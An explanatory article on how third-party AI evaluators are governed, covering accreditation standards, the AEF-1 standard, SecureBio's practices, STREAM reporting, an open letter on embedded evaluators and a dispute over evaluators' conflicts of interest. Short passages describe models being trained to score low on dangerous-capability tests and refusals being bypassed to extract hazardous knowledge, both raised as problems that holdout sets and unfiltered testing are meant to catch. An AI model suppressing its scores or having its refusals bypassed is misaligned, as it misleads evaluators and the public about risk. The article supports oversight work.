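# Governance of AI evaluation bodies: standards of conduct, self-regulation and accreditation

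## What it means to evaluate, certify, accredit and self-regulate

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system, or assesses a company's safety practices, and is neither the system's developer nor its customer. METR and Apollo Research are non-profit examples, the UK AI Security Institute is a government one, and commercial firms do similar work. Much of the attention to these evaluators concerns their dealings with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

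Buyers, insurers, investors and governments want to rely on what these evaluators report because they cannot inspect the companies directly. It therefore matters who checks the evaluators. Other industries faced this problem long ago and developed terms for it, which people in AI have borrowed rather loosely.

### First, second and third parties

The reference vocabulary is ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard that the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2020) also issues as a national standard. It covers conformity assessment, which means showing whether a product, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Its first distinction is based on who does the assessing.

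In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or something it provides, as when a developer attacks its own model to find weak points. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in what is being assessed, as when a bank tries out a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

If a company hires an outside consultant to run its internal audit but keeps control of the work, the audit still counts as first-party. Regulators who act for consumers count as second parties under ISO/IEC 17000, but writers on AI, including Brundage and colleagues, usually class government testing institutes as third parties. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom's set of interviews with practitioners, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls audit firms "the second party", although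 an independent audit firm is a third party under the ISO definitions.

ISO's vocabulary also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the result, including freedom from conflicts of interest). A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could bias it. The difference between independence and impartiality matters a good deal for AI, because a small firm with one large client may be independent and still have a strong incentive to keep that client happy.

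### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying a system

Testing a model means measuring it by a set procedure, such as giving it a hundred hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. The result applies only to the version tested, with the access and time the tester had. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion of this kind, in which a three-week evaluation through the model's public interface finds no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion would not cover a later version, or a more capable model that the company uses only internally.

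An auditor is a third party that checks whether a company meets criteria set in advance and reports the result. An auditor might ask whether staff followed the company's own rule for deciding on a release, or whether thieves could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation to avoid what they call abstraction error, which is judging the whole from a part, such as concluding that a company is well run because one of its models behaves well.

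They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. A level 1 audit takes weeks and, by their rough estimate, costs $300,000 to $600,000. Its auditors largely accept the company's statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment. A level 2 audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. It can expose gaps between written policy and actual practice but would miss a secret training run. They consider levels 3 and 4, where auditors could catch most or nearly all deception, out of reach for now. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice, with METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first examples. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so their low rating of existing audits is more credible than their case for more auditing.

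Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, person or management system meets a standard. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines a company uses to run part of its business, such as information security under the standard ISO/IEC 27001. The certifier checks that the routines exist and that people follow them. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate for its management system and still have a dangerous model, as long as it followed the required procedures for handling the danger. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17000.

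These services are sold under similar names. Sullivan complains in the Fathom interviews that "AI audit" can mean a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes, which are quite different jobs. A buyer who reads that a product has passed an "independent audit" learns very little without knowing what was audited and against which criteria.

### The chain of trust

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorized body that a tester, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial within a stated scope. A laboratory's accreditation for testing toys, for example, does not cover testing language models.

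The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set out the arrangement as five levels in *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024). They number from the top, but it is easier to start at the bottom:

- Level 5 is the company or product, with the standard that it has to meet.
- Level 4 holds the assessor's rules for a particular subject. ISO/IEC 42006, for those who certify AI management systems, belongs here.
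- Level 3 holds the assessor's general rules for a type of work, such as certifying products.
- At level 2 an accreditation body examines whether the assessor is competent to do that work.
- Level 1 holds the rules for the accreditation body itself.

In the European Union, the assessors in this chain are notified bodies, private organisations that member states designate to assess products before sale.

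Accreditation bodies have no higher authority above them, so they assess one another. Representatives of some bodies examine another against the common standard, and those in good standing join an arrangement to recognise one another's accreditations, so that a laboratory's results can be accepted abroad. Two international organisations, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), used to run these arrangements. On 1 January 2026 a single New Zealand not-for-profit replaced both, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Peer evaluation continues under the new body.

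The accreditation bodies at the top of the chain thus check each other. Their public authority varies. EU law assigns accreditation to national bodies, and the CEN and CENELEC document describes it as "the last level of public control". Under ISO/IEC 17000, an accreditation body may get its authority from a government, from contracts or from acceptance in the market. A claim of accreditation should therefore name the body that granted it.

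The standards for the bodies in the chain share a number series. Dougherty, in *Standards and Conformity Assessment*, a set of slides from an American accreditor, sorts them by the kind of body each one governs. Five matter here:

- ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies. In it ISO (2017) sets requirements for their competence, consistency and impartiality.
- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine an item and judge whether it conforms. ISO (2026) issued a new edition in March 2026 that cuts the categories of independence from three to two.
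- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories, and is probably the nearest fit for an organisation that runs tests on models. ISO (2017) applies it to laboratories of any size.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes or services. CEN and CENELEC's committee prefers it for third-party assessment of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

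Self-regulation and public oversight can also serve some of the same purposes. Under self-regulation, the members of a trade or profession write their own rules and are responsible for any enforcement. The main example in AI evaluation is AEF-1, a December 2025 standard in which a group of AI evaluators set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under public oversight, a body that has legal powers, and that evaluators or auditors do not control, inspects and disciplines them.

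### Why evaluators need governing

Readers of an evaluation can seldom tell whether it is any good. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell from outside which firms are competent, and that impressive LinkedIn profiles are little help. Accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build. Developers had already raised the same problem. At an October 2024 workshop, reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of a clear framework showing which evaluators to trust, and on what.

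There is often no agreed standard for passing an evaluation. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she works out what "good" means together with the client "a hundred percent of the time". That may be the only sensible approach for an unusual product, but it also lets the client help set the standard by which its product is judged.

Evaluators also depend on the developers whose models they evaluate. Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, mostly under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model. Evaluators' funding comes from both philanthropy and payments by developers.

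Evaluators have little to sell besides their reputation, which gives them a reason to do good work, but a bad report damages that reputation only if somebody finds out that it was bad. Public reports often leave out the method, and some do not name the evaluator. AI systems also give different answers to the same question and change with every update, so an evaluator whose finding later looks wrong can plausibly reply that the model was different then.

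### When honesty pays

A simple inequality brings these points together. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw and is deciding whether to play it down. Let *b* be what it gains from leniency, *p* the chance that someone exposes the lenient report, and *L* the loss if that happens. Compared with honesty, leniency is worth *b* − *p* × *L* on average. An evaluator that cares only about its own gain therefore reports honestly when

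*p* × *L* > *b*.

Everything that makes leniency more attractive than honesty belongs in *b*: the next contract, continued access to models, perhaps a later job at the developer, and avoiding a lawsuit from a company that dislikes the finding.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An evaluator that plays down the flaw secures a renewed contract worth $200,000 in profit. Exposure would lose it $1 million in other business, and the chance of exposure is 5%. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, a quarter of the gain, so leniency is more profitable than honesty. With *L* and *b* fixed, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 20% to reverse this. The table, also with invented figures, shows what three reforms might do.

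| Arrangement | *p* | *L* | *b* | *p* × *L* | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 5% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Self-regulation: members publish their methods and can expel a cheat | 10% | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Accreditation: an assessor repeats some of the work and can withdraw recognition | 20% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
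| Changed payment: someone other than the developer chooses and pays | 5% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

Self-regulation fails in the table only because of the figures in its row. If members really inspected each other and *p* rose to 20%, the expected loss would be $240,000 and honesty would be more profitable. Accreditation can fail just as easily. If an accreditor reads the evaluator's quality manual but never looks at a finished evaluation, *p* may stay at 5%, and even a $2 million loss then averages only $100,000. Back-checks raise *p* by having someone else repeat part of an evaluator's work to see whether the first result was true. Brundage and colleagues propose a public-oversight body, an "auditor of auditors", that could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. It could also raise *L* by fining auditors or revoking their credentials.

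Changing how evaluators are paid targets *b*, so it can work even when exposure remains unlikely. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, industry levies and regulator-run funds as possible payers, but recommend none of them yet because the evidence is thin. They also note that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the evaluator may still have future work in mind. The developer also still controls access, whoever pays. A cooling-off period, which bars people from moving between an evaluator and a company it evaluates for a set time, is meant to reduce the part of *b* that consists of job offers.

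Raising *L* can also reduce outside scrutiny where it is most valuable. Evaluators have far less capital than developers, and Brundage and colleagues expect that heavy liability would lead some to turn down work on the riskiest systems. The inequality also assumes that an evaluator knows the truth and calculates whether reporting it is in its financial interest. Plenty of evaluators care about more than money, and some will bias a finding without noticing. Fines also won't help an incompetent evaluator find a flaw it doesn't know how to look for.

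### Five questions

The cases differ a great deal in their details, so it helps to put the same five questions to each:

1. Who writes the rules? They settle what counts as leniency in the first place.
2. Who may practise? Entry requirements can keep out the incompetent, and they give those inside something to lose.
3. Who checks the work? This largely determines *p*.
4. Who can punish? This does the same for *L*.
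5. Who chooses and pays the evaluator? Most of *b* comes from here.

Brundage and colleagues' survey of practice at the end of 2025 shows how an ordinary evaluation of a frontier model with inside access was governed. The developer and the evaluator wrote the rules in a confidential contract. Any evaluator the developer invited could do the work. Outsiders could hardly check it, because the published accounts omitted so much of the method. The developer chose the evaluator, sometimes paid it, and was best placed to punish it, by withholding the next model.

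## The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard AEF-1

With private contracts like these, each evaluator has to bargain alone with a much larger company, and outsiders don't know the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum is trying to set minimum terms for all evaluators with its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, founded the forum and chairs it. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the forum as a network of third-party evaluators that develop standards for oversight together, and dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025. The forum says it aims to improve the "rigor, credibility, and impact of independent AI evaluations". A year later it had twelve member organisations, according to the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. They include METR, the standards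 group Guidelight and the civil liberties organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, as well as SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm. Bak-Coleman argues that many members have too many financial and personal ties to the AI industry for the public to accept them as independent.

Practising evaluators helped write the standard. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to it, and SecureBio describes itself as a co-developer. The standard therefore drew on practical experience, since somebody who has tried to test a model through its public interface knows what cannot be learned that way. But the same people have to follow the rules, and they would presumably have found it hard to agree on a clause that made several members lose funding or staff.

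### Prohibitions and disclosures

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and, in METR's summary, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Its clauses are worded as statements about a completed evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes two of the most important. Section 2.2 reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is normally the developer. Section 2.4 reads, "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." A checklist near the end restates the conditions as questions that an evaluator can answer after the evaluation.

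The standard therefore applies to one evaluation at a time, whereas accreditation applies to an organisation. An evaluator could meet AEF-1 in one evaluation and fail to meet it in the next because a different developer insisted on worse terms. This suits a field in which every contract is different, but a completed checklist for a specific evaluation is more useful to a reader than a general promise to follow AEF-1.

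Section 2.2 is stricter than section 2.4. An evaluation fails the standard under section 2.2 if the developer controls the evaluator, even if the evaluator discloses this. Section 2.4 allows the evaluator to have conflicts of interest as long as it discloses them, and readers have to decide how much they matter.

Suppose an evaluator is testing a model from developer A. If A controls the evaluator, the evaluation fails section 2.2. If A's rival B holds shares in the evaluator, a sub-clause of section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose the stake, and the evaluation can still meet the standard. Readers of a harsh verdict on A's model then know that B may have influenced it, but they can't measure how much. A developer that owned no part of the evaluator but supplied most of its income would be a harder case, because whether that counts as "financial control" depends on how one interprets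 the term.

Another sub-clause deals with employment. The matching checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation is employed at the same time by the developer or a direct competitor. Outsiders can sometimes check the yes-or-no answer against public profiles. The question is easy to answer because it is narrow, but Bak-Coleman objects to that narrowness, which excludes former jobs and pending offers.

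### How SecureBio applies the standard

SecureBio has published an account of how it meets AEF-1, with some further rules of its own. Another evaluator could meet the standard differently, but the account's five headings (access, conflicts, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and sensitive information) give a good idea of what the conditions involve from day to day.

SecureBio tests pre-release snapshots, which are saved versions of a model, in a form as close as possible to what customers will get. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses may still contain a lot of information about them, which someone could extract by finding a way round the refusal. SecureBio can't compel a developer to provide anything, but it can promise to list the configurations it received and to state publicly when its access was too limited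 to assess some capability or safeguard. It has to judge for itself when that is the case.

To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio commits to letting no AI developer exercise organisational or financial control over its research or assessments, and to accepting no funding that depends on the results. It asks some companies to cover the cost of running an assessment, runs other assessments without payment, and discloses which arrangement applied. It also discloses other potential conflicts that bear on the assessment, which again requires somebody to decide what is relevant.

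Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator decides how to test the model and what the results mean. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so they can point out confidential business information. The rule doesn't prevent them from also disputing the conclusions at that stage, but the evaluator makes the final decision.

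That control covers only SecureBio's own reports. A developer usually publishes its own document with a new model and can quote an outside evaluator selectively in it. SecureBio therefore issues its own report or statement alongside the company's when the results are suitable for publication, so that readers can compare them. It has done this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others.

Its reports list the evaluations it ran and the tools, settings and agent scaffolds it used (scaffolds are software that lets a model work through a task in steps). They also give the results and the period of access, and explain how any limits on access affected the judgement of risk. These details let another specialist see whether a low score might come from a weak set-up. For example, a model that fails a laboratory-planning task without a search tool might pass it with one.

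Sensitive information is the most awkward heading for a biosecurity group, because fully describing a dangerous capability could be dangerous. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by using a reference set called BioTIER or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. Developers have no authority to remove a result because it looks bad. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material makes a real difference to the conclusions. Readers can't check this judgement, but they do learn when a conclusion depends on evidence they can't see.

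SecureBio's additional practices mostly protect the tests themselves. It keeps some tasks entirely private, as a holdout set, and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the tasks it shares. Developers have a reason to want low scores on these tests, because low scores make a model look safer. If a hypothetical model solved 30% of the shared tasks and 55% of the private ones, and both sets were large and equally difficult, the gap would be a strong sign that training had lowered the score on the tasks the developer could see.

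SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't pick out individual tasks to train on, and it puts canary strings in its evaluations. These are unusual pieces of text that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. It publishes a correction when it makes a mistake or changes its mind.

These commitments bind only the evaluator. A developer that refuses to supply an unfiltered model does not violate AEF-1, and the evaluator can either turn down the work or tell readers what access it lacked.

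### The first adopters

SecureBio, METR and Transluce had become early adopters of AEF-1 by September 2026. Staff from SecureBio and METR helped write the standard, and Transluce chairs the forum that issued it. Their adoption is evidence that working evaluators can meet the standard's conditions, but much weaker evidence that an evaluator with no part in writing them would choose to.

Transluce published an AEF-1 disclosure with its mental health evaluation of 31 August 2026. It had generated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 AI model variants and 157 simulated users in crisis, covering suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. The models came from American developers and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Automated judges scored them on 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

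OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the interfaces that programmers use. OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised information about real conversations. The results were mostly favourable to developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models from the cooperating companies (GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5).

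Readers who want to know what those companies got in return for their help can consult a template of the legal agreement they signed with Transluce, which Transluce published along with the AEF-1 disclosure. It also released the transcripts, the scoring rules and more than a million individual judgements. Anyone who doubts the favourable figures can rescore a sample of conversations, which comes close to a back-check. The released material can't settle every doubt, however. The consumer apps no longer offer the older models, so Transluce could reach them only through the programmers' interface, and it warned that they may have behaved differently there.

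The template could also help other evaluators, because a developer that has already agreed to terms with Transluce will find it harder to tell a smaller organisation that such terms are impossible.

METR included an AEF-1 checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI among others. It used the standard again in November to assess Anthropic, shortly before the company went public. In the second checklist, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time.

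The "No" was accurate, because someone discussing a job doesn't yet have it, but it didn't reveal the talks. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for them, so METR appears to have volunteered the information even though the question didn't cover it. Section 2.4 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which is broader than the employment question.

In each case the evaluator reported on its own compliance. Under the ISO definitions that is a first-party assessment, even when the evaluator is a third party to the developer. Publishing the answers still does some good, because a false "No" is a definite statement that a former colleague or a journalist can disprove. In terms of the earlier inequality, this raises both the chance of exposure and the damage from being caught. The effect is limited to the facts that the checklist covers. If an evaluator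 softened a paragraph after a difficult phone call, in most cases only the people on the call would know.

### STREAM, a standard for reporting the tests

AEF-1 mainly covers the conditions under which an evaluation takes place. A companion effort from August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), covers how to describe the tests. It sets out what a report should contain for readers to understand a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help somebody do serious harm. McCaslin, Alaga and their colleagues, who came from METR, SecureBio, the research institute GovAI, Stanford HAI and other organisations, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological weapons.

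Its main target is the model report, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. McCaslin and colleagues complain that these reports look like scientific papers but leave out basic details of method. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. Unless the report documents such a change properly, nobody can compare the new score with earlier ones.

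STREAM's checklist has six groups of questions:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what result would count as worrying or reassuring, and an example question with the model's response.
- **Test construction and scoring:** how many questions there were, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed.
- **Model elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to bring out its best performance.
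- **Model performance:** typical and best scores, the uncertainty in them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance:** how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would make no sense.
- **Interpretation:** what the results imply about risk, and what evidence would overturn that conclusion.

An invented example shows why such details matter. A report states that a model scored 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, "below the expert level" of 70%. If the test had 30 questions, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 30, or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 42% to 78%, so the test can't rule out that the model matches the experts. With 300 questions the interval shrinks to about 54% to 66%, and the claim looks much better. (This treats the experts' score as exact.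 In reality it has an error of its own, which is one reason to ask how many experts there were and how the testers recruited them.)

Even the larger test would be reassuring only if the testers had used a suitable version of the model. Some reports give results only for models with their safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would if someone bypassed them. A model that scores 60% with refusals active might score much higher without them.

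STREAM's questions about interpretation go beyond statistics. It asks how long staff had to consider the results before the company deployed the model. If they had two days, a reader may reasonably suspect that the results had little influence on the decision. STREAM also asks for any notable disagreement over what the results meant, so a company that follows it can't present a disputed interpretation as unanimous.

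When some of the information would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. This is practical, but the public must then rely on another evaluator whose work it can't inspect.

STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A weak test could meet every criterion if it were fully described, although the description would help an expert see how weak it was. STREAM has a clear advantage over AEF-1's self-reported answers because anyone with the model report can check whether it gives the number of questions or the grading method. A critic can therefore score a company's report without its permission, whereas nobody outside an evaluation can easily check whether the developer interfered with it.

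### The open letter on embedded evaluators

Neither standard obliges a developer to let anyone in. In September 2026 the forum turned to the developers themselves with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and people. The heads of several developers had just called for such arrangements, and the letter, dated 18 September, links to posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It welcomes their interest and asks all frontier developers to embed evaluators on five conditions:

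1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and offer no reward that depends on the findings.
2. **A range of views.** Each developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them reveal where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
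3. **Transparency.** Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. They may redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against hostile lawsuits, and funding that they can be confident will survive an unflattering report.
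5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff candidly and one to one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders is exempt.

In places the letter is stricter than AEF-1. Section 2.2 of the standard rules out control by the developer under evaluation, whereas the letter rules out ownership or governance by any frontier developer. In the earlier example, section 2.2 would allow rival B to hold a controlling stake in the evaluator of A's model, but this would breach the letter's first condition. The fifth condition also goes far beyond what an evaluator can promise on its own. It would give SecureBio a claim to the unfiltered models that it now has to request.

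The second condition is probably the letter's best protection against a lenient evaluator. When only one organisation has seen inside a company, nobody else can contradict it. If two have had the same access and are free to publish their differences, each knows that the other may report what it leaves out. This works only where their subjects overlap, so it would not help if a company embedded one group for biology and another for cybersecurity.

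The fourth condition, which deals with the incentive to please the developer, is the hardest to put into practice. The letter calls for funding mechanisms that evaluators can rely on but doesn't specify whose money they would use. It also protects "reasonable" methods, but a developer that dislikes a result is likely to consider the method unreasonable. The fifth condition may make the first harder to keep. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff will learn far more than outsiders can, but some will also make friends there or consider working there.

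More than 100 people had signed the letter when the forum published it, and Transluce later put the number above 200. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yejin Choi; Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency; and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the signatures do not commit any organisation. The heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Humane Intelligence also signed, as did staff of METR and SecureBio. The experience of these evaluators makes them good judges of what an embedded evaluator needs, but organisations like theirs are also candidates for the work.

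Bak-Coleman compares the model to resident nuclear safety inspectors. In the United States, those inspectors work for a government regulator with legal powers, whereas an embedded evaluator under the letter's proposal would enter a company at the company's invitation. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside oversight, including access for other independent researchers.

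The AI Evaluator Forum acknowledges that a list of conditions is only a start. In its letter, it gives AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and calls for such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", but it doesn't say who should enforce them. A developer that signs a contract containing such terms is already legally bound by them. But the evaluator would have to sue to enforce the contract, and it might well hesitate while hoping for access to the company's next model.

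## The 2026 dispute over evaluators' conflicts of interest

An evaluator might go easy on a developer in the hope of future access. Joe Bak-Coleman argued in two blog posts that shared donors, job moves and family ties could have the same effect, and that AEF-1 does little about most of them. His first post, of 28 November 2026, is about who funds and staffs the AI Evaluator Forum's members. People involved in the forum's work then contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, and his second post, of 3 December, is a hostile reading of it.

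### Shared donors and job moves

Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities that set up evaluators, while staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and many of whose donors worry about AI catastrophes.

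His main example of someone who has moved between jobs is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at a Georgetown University research centre and directed the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. This career is good evidence of how small the field is, but it only weakly supports a claim of a current conflict of interest, because nothing in the post suggests that Hedley still has a stake in OpenAI.

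*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an earlier critique, gives the most detailed account of the donors. It concerns Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of non-profit work on AI, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the research group that METR split off from.

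METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

METR lists other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. The rule stops an Anthropic engineer from paying for a review of Anthropic but, as METR summarises it, doesn't cover investors who work elsewhere.

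METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers meter and sell the use of their models. Gyges puts their value in the millions of dollars and doubts that METR would ever resell them, but a developer can still withdraw them.

Foundation funding gives an evaluator a weaker incentive to soften its findings than funding from the developer does. A developer that pays for its own evaluation can punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. A foundation whose donors own shares in the developer would have to connect the report with a fall in the value of those shares and then hold it against the evaluator. The foundation may also have made the grant because its donors fear AI, in which case an alarming report would please them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had singled out some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism as well as to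 AI companies. These ties could easily bias findings in opposite directions.

Even so, the sums are large enough to matter. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan also reported that the funder's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. An evaluator whose findings spoiled one of those listings would reduce the funding available for its own work.

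Shared donors also weaken a safeguard in the forum's open letter, which asks developers to embed several evaluators so that they can contradict one another. Evaluators that all depend on the same few foundations may miss the same problems.

### Gaps in the checklist

Bak-Coleman begins his second post with an invented evaluator, Andy, who co-founds an AI company in which his father invests. Andy then gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation that his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He worries that if he writes a harsh report, he will lose the job offer and won't be invited to evaluate the company again, so he writes a lenient one. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

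Even without specific questions on the form, Andy violates the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts if he keeps quiet about his father, his sister and the job offer. But he decides for himself which conflicts are relevant, and people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. If the form asks about a specific conflict, he has to disclose it or lie.

Recent employment is the clearest gap, since the checklist asks only about current jobs. By contrast, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman found two people whom a similar window would have caught:

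- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI among others. The web page that Bak-Coleman cites for the move dates from September 2025, only eight months earlier. Cunningham's old job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health evaluation, which covered GPT-4o.

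The *PNAS* window determines which interests are recent enough to count, and doesn't by itself exclude anyone. A similar clause in AEF-1 would have added a line about each man and left both on their teams. It would require almost no effort, and it's hard to see a good argument against it.

Control by a competitor is a harder case. As the earlier example of developers A and B showed, AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator but does not forbid the competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman's current example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI has since taken it on as an assessor, though he notes that it is not clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control.

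He compares this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Under these rules, a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device counts as relevant, and a panel member with one may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. That works because other panel members can vote. An evaluation organisation controlled by a rival has nobody without a conflict who could take over the decision, so the equivalent rule would be to turn down the work.

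Conflicts of interest involving relatives are less scandalous than Andy's story suggests, since rules in medicine often leave out some relatives too. Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, requires its researchers to report financial interests of any size held by themselves, a spouse or domestic partner, and dependent children, but not shares held by an adult sister. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Conflicts of Interest* (2020) goes further by including members of the household and other "covered relationships". It treats a matter as a possible conflict if the facts would lead a reasonable person to question someone's impartiality.

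Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he had joined after the investigation ended. That is a reasonable answer about the board seat, although outsiders can't know when discussions about it began. Rules about friendships are even harder to write than rules about family ties. METR acknowledged, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself.

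Another gap Bak-Coleman identifies is the donors' own investments. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, particularly when the money comes through a pooled fund, as some of METR's does. A rule could cover only donors who supply, say, at least a tenth of an evaluator's income, since it would be silly to ask every small donor for a list of shares.

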